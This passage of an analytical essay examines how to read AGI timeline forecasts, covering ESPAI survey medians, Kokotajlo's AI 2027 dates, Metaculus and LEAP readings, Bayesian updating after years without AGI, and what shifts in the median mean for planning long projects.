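The researchers who gave probabilities for set dates came fairly close to this pattern. Their mean answer for HLMI within ten years was 18% and their median was 10%. Adamczewski also reports a 15th percentile of 0% and an 85th percentile of 50%, so at least 15% of them answered 0% and at least 15% answered 50% or more. The highest 15% of answers must have contributed at least 7.5 points (15% of 50) of the 18-point mean. The lower half contributed at most 3.5 points, because 15% of respondents answered 0% and the next 35% answered no more than 10%.

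ESPAI didn't ask these researchers about a four-year horizon, so their part of the 10% by 2027 comes from fitted curves. A lognormal curve through their median answers for 10 and 20 years gives about a 1% chance of HLMI within four years. The other half of the sample named dates, and a curve through that group's median answers for 10% and 50% probability gives about 7%. The published 10% is higher than both figures because it also includes the people who expect HLMI very soon.

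Many of those who named dates did see early arrival as a real possibility, though. Half gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and at least 15% of them gave it that chance by 2025.

Small averages can mislead in the same way on other subjects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports AI researchers' estimates of the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience in 2024. The mean was about 12%, but the median was 1%. At least half of the researchers answered 1% or less, so "researchers see a one in eight chance" would misstate their view.

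The 10% year from ESPAI's latest round would show whether researchers' near-term expectations rose as the median moved earlier, but Portfolio's account of that round gives only 50% years. We can estimate it roughly by assuming the combined forecast kept its 2023 shape, in which the 10% point was one-sixth as far away as the median. The median wait was 18 years, so the 10% point would be three years after December 2024, at the end of 2027. The 10% year would then be the same as in the 2023 forecast, even though the median moved five years earlier.

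### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is easier to interpret because it describes one person's beliefs. Early in 2026 he gave a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 10% to 90% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

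Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for such AI to arrive, but he thought it probably wouldn't exist by then. *AI 2027* likewise used his most likely year, though according to Astral Codex Ten, 2027 had also been his median when the project began.

A detailed scenario tends to give an early date. Suppose a project faces ten possible setbacks, each with an independent 7% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 48%, so at least one setback is more likely than not. Yet the story with no setbacks is still by far the most likely single story, since the chance of one particular setback and no others is less than 4%. A writer who chooses the most likely next step throughout will therefore describe a project that finishes before her own median date.

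The team wanted a story of this kind. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team thought there were no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

One critic thought it was still a bit disingenuous to set the scenario in the most likely year, 2027, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. He warned that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would decide the authors had been wrong all along and miss the point of the scenario. He would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030.

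An author replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the team is open about it. The author added that moving a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work, and that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view instead of a compromise. The author conceded that pushing for a date between their views would probably have been reasonable. Another defender compared the scenario to a work plan. Someone might describe four months of steps for a project and still expect it to take six, because the plan leaves out delays she can't name in advance.

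These are good reasons for setting the story in 2027, but weaker ones for putting the year in the title, because the title reached far more people than the explanation did. The confusion also distorted later coverage. Longterm Wiki's summary of the authors' clarification lists the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent among the outlets that compared the old most likely year with new medians. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of 2030 suggests a three-year delay, but his median had moved by about two years and his most likely year by about one. Even those comparisons are rough because the milestones weren't identical.

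By November 2026 he again expected an early arrival. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". His group gave a range of 35–65% for the probability that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028. That is a different milestone, but the range shows how uncertain a forecast that names a single year can be.

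### From a cumulative probability to a yearly chance

Forecasts for different horizons are hard to compare until they are in the same unit. If p is the probability of arrival within n years and the chance is the same every year, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 10% chance within four years comes to 2.6% a year. Dividing 10 by 4 gives almost the same answer, but the error grows with the probability. For a 90% chance within four years, division gives 22.5% a year instead of the correct 44%.

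With a whole distribution, there is no need to assume a constant chance. The chance of arrival between t₁ and t₂, given that AGI hasn't arrived by t₁, is

[F(t₂) − F(t₁)] / [1 − F(t₁)]

This table applies the formula to Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution, divided by US presidential term. The last column assumes a constant chance within each term and three years remaining in the current one.

| Period | Probability | Probability if it hasn't arrived earlier | Chance per year |
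|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | | |

The 35% for the second term is his estimate as of early 2026. If the first term ended without such AI, the same beliefs would imply a 49% chance for the second, because 35 is nearly half of the remaining 72. The yearly chance then falls in the third term. That makes sense if another four years without success would suggest that the fast routes to such AI don't work.

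The next table converts published near-term figures into yearly chances. The Metaculus and tournament figures come from 80,000 Hours, and the LEAP figure is adjusted to remove the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Forecast | Early figure | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 27% by the end of 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | 25% by 2029 | 7–9% |
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2023 | 10% by 2027 | 2.6% |
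| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 20% by 2039 | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 25% by 2047 | 1.1% |
| ESPAI, FAOL, 2023 | 10% by 2037 | 0.7% |

The forecasts use different definitions, and assuming a constant yearly chance probably overstates the chance in the first few years for forecasts with long horizons. Even so, the highest yearly chance is about fourteen times the lowest. A headline could report both ESPAI figures as "10%", but one implies a yearly chance more than three times the other because its horizon is shorter.

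### What a year without AGI refutes

When a year passes without AGI, a forecaster has to remove that year's probability and rescale the rest, which moves the median later even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. If no such AI had arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo's new median would be the date when his original cumulative probability reached 64%, just after January 2033. His median would then be about four years away, as it was in early 2026. He would only have followed his original distribution, though critics might accuse him of moving the goalposts.

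An old survey can be updated in the same way. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that let respondents choose any year from 2012 onwards. Their median answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. The first answer also implied a 90% chance that it would not arrive by 2022, so its absence then doesn't make the forecast wrong. The 2040 median is out of date, however, because it doesn't account for the years that have since passed without such a machine. If we fit a lognormal curve to those two points, counting from 2012, and update it for no such machine by the end of 2026, the median moves to 2046.

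A year without AGI is also evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 1%, 10% and 40% chance of arriving next year, and a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to have the right number. If the year ends without AGI, she multiplies her trust in each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to that outcome (0.99, 0.90 and 0.60), then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

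| Chance given to AGI each year | Trust at the start | After one year without AGI | After five years without AGI | If AGI arrives in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 40% | 59% | 2% |
| 10% | 33% | 36% | 36% | 20% |
| 40% | 33% | 24% | 5% | 78% |

One year without AGI cuts the reader's trust in the 40% forecaster by more than a quarter. The 10% forecaster's share of trust rises slightly, because the 40% forecaster loses so much. If the reader compares each of them only with the 1% forecaster, starting from equal trust, the 10% forecaster's share falls from 50% to 48% and the 40% forecaster's falls to 38%.

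The five-year column assumes that everyone keeps repeating the same number, which real forecasters rarely do, but it still gives a fair idea of how quickly trust shifts. Relative to the 1% forecaster, the odds on the 10% forecaster take about seven years without AGI to halve, while those on the 40% forecaster take less than a year and a half. AGI's arrival would be much stronger evidence, and would leave the 1% forecaster with almost no trust after a single year.

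The same arithmetic applies to 2027. The November 2026 forecasts give a 35–65% probability that AI still won't be able to automate all white-collar work at the end of that year. If that turns out to be the case, the odds of the forecasts being right, relative to a sceptic who gave such AI a 5% chance, would fall by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.7. This would be meaningful evidence against the forecasts, but far from enough to refute them. If companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down in the meantime, the year would hardly test the forecasts, since they assume no such slowdown.

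A forecast is much easier to test if it gives a deadline with near certainty. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI amounting to a nation of highly intelligent people would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If it hasn't come by the end of 2027, that would be weak evidence against his view, because he said only "possibly". The end of 2030 is a stronger test. If "almost certainly" means 95% and a sceptic gives such AI a 5% chance of arriving by then, its failure to arrive would cut the odds of Amodei's view against the sceptic's by a factor of 19.

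### Can people estimate small probabilities?

Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself, so it is hard to know whether their probabilities are well calibrated. Small probabilities take especially long to check. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only 0.98 to 0.90. A ratio of 20 to 1 would require about 35 independent events with the same two forecasts, none of which happened.

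People also answer in round numbers. Rounding 52% to 50% changes a forecast little, but rounding 3% to 5% increases it by two-thirds. When many people choose the same few numbers, the median can jump between them. ESPAI's general question about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power had a median answer of 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave at least 10% when the team combined three versions of the question in the latest round. If just over one in a hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have dropped below 10%.

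An answer of exactly 0% is harder to interpret. The respondent may think the event is impossible, or may mean "less than 1%" or "too unlikely to bother with". Few can mean a literal zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If all the zeros for FAOL within ten years meant 1%, the median would rise from 0% to 1%, but the mean of 6% would rise by only half a percentage point to one point.

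Some of the low probabilities are inconsistent with each other. 80,000 Hours reports that ESPAI's median estimate for a machine able to do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. The median estimates for HLMI were higher, at 10% and 30% by the same years, although HLMI would also be able to do an AI researcher's tasks. These estimates came from different questions, and perhaps from different people, but the mismatch is too large to be explained by rounding.

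The most extreme case comes from a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and included examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The ESPAI team's example of a nearly millionfold gap appears to be the same result, though the team says the question was about existential risk from AI.

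The second version changed both the answer format and the examples, so the result doesn't show whether the odds format or the list of rare events had more effect, though both could matter. Percentages make 1% seem very small, even though it is enormous for an event that might have a one in a million chance. A list of rare accidents pushes answers the other way, by getting people to think in terms of one in millions. The experiment also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, or whether the respondents had a stable estimate at all.

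A LEAP co-author replied that this was a problem of measuring low probabilities, which he distinguished from the general effect of wording. He added that LEAP was testing its own sensitivity to framing. More reassuringly, Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that ESPAI asked researchers about extinction in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the exact description of the catastrophe matters little. But the questions all asked for percentages, so they can't show whether asking for odds would have changed the answers.

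Avoiding numbers makes the problem worse. In Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, says there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI will cause a disaster that kills very many people. One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 30%. According to the magazine, even the people most worried about such disasters mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

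### How seriously should one take a 10% chance?

ESPAI's estimate of 10% by 2027 is clearly due in part to the format of the question. The survey supplied the 10% to half of the respondents, and the typical answers of the other half imply a much lower chance over four years. It would be wrong to report that most AI researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

Dismissing the figure because a different format once turned 5% into 1 in 15 million would also be a mistake. That effect can explain why someone who believes the chance is tiny types 1% or 5%, but it can't easily explain an answer of 50%. The answers of 50% or more would have kept the ten-year mean at 7.5% or above even if every lower answer had really meant zero. They would not have kept the median up in the same way, because the median depends on the middle answers, which are small enough for rounding and format to matter.

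The case for taking the early figure seriously depends mostly on whether the confident minority might be right. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts think will explode and 70% think won't. No sensible passenger would ignore the danger just because the experts disagree. The comparison works if the passenger can't tell which experts are better informed. If she knows that the worried experts have predicted an explosion before every flight, she should give them less weight.

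Researchers' record on nearer milestones gives some reason to take the minority's early forecasts seriously. According to 80,000 Hours, ESPAI's respondents in 2022 expected AI to start writing simple Python code around 2027. A year later they had moved that date to 2025, and AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. Writing simple code is far from doing every task better than a human, so the error doesn't show that HLMI is close. But a majority that has expected progress too late isn't in a strong position to treat the chance of early arrival as zero.

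## When the median moves from one survey to the next, what has changed?

ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 one. That 19-year change doesn't directly measure how far researchers revised their beliefs, since each round surveyed a different set of people, and a median also tends to move later just because time passes without HLMI arriving.

The respondent totals below come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page for the latest round. The latest 50% year comes from Portfolio.

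| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Wait from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 37–38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The two figures for 2022 come from the same answers, before and after the team cleaned the data and adjusted its code. The latest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so 2042 may not reflect what researchers think now.

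The forecast date and the wait until that date can give quite different impressions of the same change. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) pointed out that the wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37. The date had moved by only two years. A reader who saw only the dates might have concluded that researchers' views had barely changed in those six years.

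### How a median moves without any news

Ruth's median is the end of 2040, and she gives AGI a 2.5% chance of arriving in 2027. If it doesn't arrive that year, she removes the 2.5%, leaving 97.5%. Half of that is 48.75%, so her new median is where her original running total reaches 51.25% (2.5% + 48.75%). She had put 2% on each year after 2040, so her median moves about seven months later, into 2041.

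In general, if u years pass without AGI, the new median m′ satisfies

F(m′) = [1 + F(u)] / 2

When F(u) is small, the median moves later by about F(u) / (2f(m)), where f(m) is the probability per year around the old median. The shift is therefore large if the forecaster expected AGI fairly soon, or if she spread her later probability over many years.

Fourteen months passed between the last two rounds of ESPAI. This is how far a median 24 years away would drift in that time under the models used earlier.

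| Model | Median moves later by |
|---|---|
| Lognormal, s = 1.2 | 0.2 years |
| Lognormal, s = 1.4, fitted to the 2023 results | 0.7 years |
| Known constant yearly chance | 1.2 years |
| Uncertain yearly chance | 2.3 years |

If the yearly chance of AGI is known and constant, the median wait is always 24 years, so the median date moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI. The lognormal curves put little probability on the first 14 months, so getting through those months without AGI removes little. The median date moves fastest for someone unsure of the yearly chance, because each year without AGI also lowers her estimate of that chance. If her estimate falls from 1 in 21 to 1 in 22 over a year, her median wait grows from 20 years to 21, so her median date moves two years later.

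Without any news, the 2047 median would probably have moved to about 2048. It moved to 2042 instead, so opinion shifted by closer to six years than five.

The correction matters more over longer periods. Between 2016 and 2022, a constant yearly chance would have moved the median from 2061 to 2067, and a lognormal curve with s = 1.2 would have moved it to about 2064. The actual 2022 median was 2059 or 2060, so researchers' beliefs had shifted four to eight years earlier, even though the median itself moved by only one or two years.

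A forecaster can expect her median to move later even though she expects no change, on average, in her probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date. Ruth gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, including a 2.5% chance of arriving in 2027. Her 50% will rise to 100% if AGI arrives in 2027 and fall to 48.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 50%. Her median usually moves a little later because AGI probably won't arrive in any given year, and the small chance of early arrival balances these many small delays.

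### Different respondents or different beliefs?

The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the largest in the series and the hardest to interpret. ESPAI recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, so some of the shift could come from the new respondents. A fairer comparison would use only respondents who had published in the original two venues.

Both of the latest rounds drew respondents from the same six venues, and a change in who responded would have to be very large to explain the five-year move. The lognormal curve fitted to the 2023 results gives HLMI about a 43% chance by 2042, so the respondents' average chance for that date had to rise by about seven points, to 50%. Suppose one group of researchers gives HLMI a 70% chance by 2042 and everyone else gives 30%. If nobody changed their mind, the 70% group would have to grow from a third of the respondents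 to half in 14 months. The sampling error in the difference between the rounds is roughly a year, which is also too small to explain the move.

A change in who was willing to reply could also have moved the median, and the response rate did fall from 15% to 10%. But the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who probably expect HLMI earlier than academics do. If their share of the sample fell between the last two surveys, the five-year move understates the change in the field.

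Changes in wording probably contributed little. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2022 and 2016. The 50% year for full automation of labor (FAOL) has also moved earlier since 2022, by 48 years and then by another 18. 80,000 Hours notes that respondents' dates for most of the narrower tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The most likely explanation for most of the movement since 2022 is therefore that AI researchers came to expect faster progress, though the exact number of years is uncertain.

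Identical wording matters because a new question can shift the median more than any change in opinion. Adding the October 2026 Cybernews poll, reported by Playtech, to the ESPAI series would make the median wait fall from 18 years to about two and a half. Most of that fall could come from the poll's much easier definition and its small sample.

### Asking the same people twice

A survey team can rule out a change in who responds by asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in spring 2026 with a question from LEAP's first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 "technology of the decade", electricity a level 8 "technology of the century" and agriculture a level 9 "technology of the millennium". The same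 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, about nine months apart.

The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small moves, but a matched panel can detect small moves because the stable differences between people cancel out. If answers vary between people with a standard deviation σ, and each person's two answers have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average change among n people is

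σ · √(2(1 − ρ) / n)

The correlation ρ between the answers to the two surveys is zero when each survey samples n different people. If ρ is 0.8, a matched panel measures the change as precisely as two separate samples that are each five times its size.

The institute also reports how individuals' forecasts changed, which can't be measured with separate samples. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If these shares refer to the 264, about 40 people made large upward revisions and 29 made large downward ones. If large revisions were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time, so they are poor evidence of a trend on their own. The averages are better evidence, because both rose by between two and three standard errors if individual changes had a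 standard deviation of about one level and the two groups kept their Wave 2 proportions.

Counting how many experts consider each level the most likely exaggerates how much their views have changed. Among the matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. But a panelist counts as having switched even if she only goes from 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 to 33% and 34%, which is barely a change of mind.

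People who stay in a matched panel for nine months may differ from those who leave, and answering questions about AI every month probably makes panelists follow the news more closely than their colleagues do. The institute's comparison also concerns AI's impact rather than its arrival date, so it doesn't show whether the same people, if asked in 2025, would have given a year later than 2050.

### Moves that reversed

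ESPAI's median has moved earlier in every round, but it has been measured only four times. Forecasts measured more often have moved both earlier and later.

In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of January 2032. Two months later, users had moved it to April 2030. By August 2025 it was back in 2032, and 80,000 Hours gives 2033 for February 2026. The newest reading found, from 26 October 2026, was November 2030. The last column below is based on a lognormal curve fitted to each reading.

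| Reading | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 41% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 49% |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 41% |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 56% |

Some of the median's shift to a later date in 2025 was only drift, the change that comes from time passing without AGI. A median this close drifts quickly because the months that have just passed held a larger share of the probability. On the February curve, six months without AGI would move the median later by about eight months, almost a third of the 27 months it actually moved.

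The same correction makes the later move earlier look larger. If forecasters had learned nothing between December 2024 and October 2026 except that AGI hadn't arrived, their median would have moved from January 2032 to late 2034. The published date moved 14 months earlier, but the change in belief was closer to four years. (Metaculus isn't a fixed panel either. The number of forecasters grew by about a third over the period.)

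The distribution narrowed, which the median doesn't show. Between the first and last readings, the 25% date moved eight months later and the 75% date moved six and a half years earlier. Forecasters assigned much less probability to very late dates, but no more to the years before 2028.

Metaculus' companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median of December 2026 in December 2024. The median was June 2028 around June 2026, and September 2027 by late October. In the October reading, the 25th percentile was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may think an existing system already qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts. Removing the past dates moves the median from September 2027 to some time in 2028.

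Members of the AI Futures Project also moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April 2026, the project moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Some of the reasons it listed were new evidence, such as the performance of the latest models on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Another was that METR had released a new version of the measure, which showed a faster trend.

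Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings of task length. At his estimated rate of one doubling every four months, that is about six months, or roughly a third of the whole revision.

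By August the group had new methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead mostly extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his median of five months per doubling, the simple version of the model gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, it gives November 2027. Changing the doubling time, which is uncertain, by six weeks thus moves the date by six months.

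Their forecasts got only slightly shorter that August. Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolations from uplift, revenue and METR's measure all gave similar dates. They admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. If they did choose parameters that way, the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems.

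The August update also redefined the forecasts, which from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Part of any difference between the older and newer medians could therefore come from the change in the question.

### How stable is one reading?

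The same near-term forecast commonly shifts by a year or two between readings, and the shift often doesn't last. A person's view can change even while they are explaining it. In the comments on the April update, one forecaster wrote that his view was between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers again and found he was much closer to Lifland. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

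Larger moves have lasted better than smaller ones. Metaculus's median was about 50 years away in 2020, and no reversal since then has brought it close to that. ESPAI's median moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, then moved again in the same direction. A reader could reasonably ignore a one-year change in a Metaculus median until another reading confirms it, but not a change that halves the remaining wait.

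Reversals also don't show that the forecasters were careless, because new evidence can point either way, and even someone who followed it perfectly would sometimes reverse an earlier revision. But the date of a reading matters, since within six months someone quoting Metaculus could have reported either a 49% or a 41% chance of AGI within five years.

### What do misses on shorter questions show?

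Forecasters' long-range medians can't be checked yet, but some of their predictions about individual milestones can. In the spring wave, LEAP's panelists predicted how long the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human would need to do it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

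On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project had estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months, which would raise the record from 1.5 hours to about six by the end of the year. The experts therefore expected growth to slow markedly from the recent trend. Most of the growth they expected for the rest of the year happened within three weeks.

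Their longer forecast implied a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings in four years, or about one every three years. The trend would have to flatten almost at once. An expert may have good reasons to expect a trend to flatten, but perhaps many panelists answered the two questions without comparing them.

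ESPAI's respondents made a similar error when they expected AI to write simple Python code several years later than it did, and both groups in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to benchmark results that AI later achieved. But forecasters have sometimes expected too much. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that date passed with the question still open. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated that real progress had gone at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. Between the two estimates, the team dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so part of the rise may come from grading a different list.

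How much should a miss on a short question move a distant median? That depends on how closely the two are related. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about near-term progress and about the logarithm of the wait for AGI both follow bell curves, with a correlation of size r between faster progress and a shorter wait. If progress turns out k standard deviations faster than she expected, her new median wait is

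m · e^(−r·k·s)

For LEAP's experts, m is 24 years and s is about 0.8. The table shows the effect of a surprise of one standard deviation.

| Correlation r | New median wait | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 years | 1.8 years earlier |
| 0.3 | 18.9 years | 5.1 years earlier |
| 0.5 | 16.1 years | 7.9 years earlier |

Nobody has measured r. It is probably well below 0.5 for METR's measure, because that measure covers software tasks, while LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who thinks AGI is far off because of obstacles in legal work, medicine or management learns little about them from results on software tasks. Epoch AI's finding about the AI Digest forecasters also suggests that r is low, since those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the next year's progress no better than the rest. A surprise of this size therefore justifies moving a median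 of 2050 by perhaps two to five years, but not moving it to 2030.

Several misses in the same direction justify a larger shift than a single miss, but not one proportional to their number. Most of them share a cause, faster progress in language models, so ten benchmarks passed earlier than forecast may amount to only two or three independent surprises. The misses are stronger evidence about the forecasters' habits than about when AGI will arrive. A panel that keeps predicting too little progress for the coming year should raise its next one-year forecast before the results come in, regardless of its forecast for 2050.

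## When does a shift of a few years change what one should do?

Someone about to start a six-year project needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before the project produces results. A shift in the median matters to her only if it changes that probability. For example, a forecast with a median 20 years away and a wider one with a median 30 years away could both give a 16% chance, so the choice between them wouldn't affect her decision.

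### How much better must a slow project be?

Suppose a project pays off after L years and loses all its value if AGI arrives first. If F(L) is the probability that AGI arrives within L years, the project's expected value is 1 − F(L) times what it would otherwise be.

The philosopher Toby Ord allows about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to influence people. He also sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. By this he roughly means AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. A book therefore keeps 80% of the value he would assign it if he ignored AI. Ord used to think it was too late to write another one, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

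His median is 2038, and his 10% point is three years away. A lognormal curve through those two points gives a 21% chance within five years, close to his own figure. With the same log-spread, moving his median three years later would let the book keep about 85% of its value instead of 79%. Moving it three years earlier would reduce that to 71%, so neither change would make a very good book idea a bad one.

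Choosing between two projects takes one more step. A six-year project beats a one-year project if, ignoring AGI, it is more than this many times as valuable:

[1 − F(1)] / [1 − F(6)]

With a lognormal forecast and a log-spread of 1.2, the break-even values are as follows.

| Median wait | Chance that AGI arrives within six years | How many times as valuable the six-year project must be |
|---|---|---|
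| 20 years | 16% | 1.18 |
| 23 years | 13% | 1.15 |
| 10 years | 34% | 1.46 |
| 13 years | 26% | 1.33 |
| 5 years | 56% | 2.07 |
| 8 years | 41% | 1.61 |

A shift in the median changes the choice only if the slow project's advantage lies between the break-even values before and after the shift. When the median moves from 20 to 23 years, that range is 1.15 to 1.18, and hardly anyone can estimate a project's value that precisely. When it moves from 5 to 8 years, the range is 1.6 to 2.1, so a six-year project that is twice as valuable changes from the wrong choice to the right one. The same project is the right choice with a median of either 20 or 23 years.

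If the slow project's advantage were equally likely to be any multiple from one to three, the three-year shift would change the decision in about 2% of cases when the median is distant and 23% when it is close.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI gives similar answers and a simpler rule. If the slow project takes d years longer than the fast one and the median is m years away, the slow project must be 2^(d/m) times as valuable to be an equally good choice. For five extra years, that multiple is about 1.19 with a median of 20 years and 2 with a median of 5 years.

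The width of the forecast can matter more than a three-year shift. With a median of 20 years, the break-even value is 1.07 if the log-spread is 0.8 and 1.24 if it is 1.5, a difference about five times as large as the effect of moving the median to 23 years. A three-year delay also matters more if the whole distribution slides later instead of stretching, in which case the break-even value falls from 1.18 to 1.06.

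These calculations also assume that AGI makes an unfinished project worthless. Ord expects AGI to disrupt such plans badly, but they may keep some of their value. If they kept half their value, the break-even values for medians of 5 and 8 years would fall to 1.33 and 1.23, and the same shift would change far fewer decisions.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord thinks people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree a great deal, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of those who disagree with her are wrong. Many experts also have wide distributions. In Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, the next US presidential term was the most likely one for AGI's arrival, but Ord points out that people who planned only for that term would ignore a substantial chance of earlier arrival and miss the opportunities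 that a later one would bring.

Ord warns that government ministers may misuse the uncertainty by adopting whichever date suits them, on the grounds that experts can't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't.

The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, so people who wait for it to resolve will have only crude emergency measures left.

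Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This avoids having to pick a date, but it works only if governments can respond in the time left after the event. A government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law can't wait for an event that comes one year before AGI. Sarma and colleagues also list preparations that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, including technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.

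Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply, and could discourage useful research. People tend to underrate these drawbacks because nobody can count the innovations that never happened.

A company can act without settling on a date for AGI. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats a broad range of dates as plausible, including dates before 2030, and concludes that leading developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if AGI comes soon. A three-year shift in a distant median would barely affect that conclusion. In a forecast made at the end of 2026, moving the median from 2040 to 2043 would lower the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from about 15% to 11%, assuming a log-spread of 1.2.

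Planning for a range of dates also means including work that takes years to produce results. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building an organisation and training students. In 2009 he helped start Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income over their careers. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He doubts he could have done nearly as much good just by donating.

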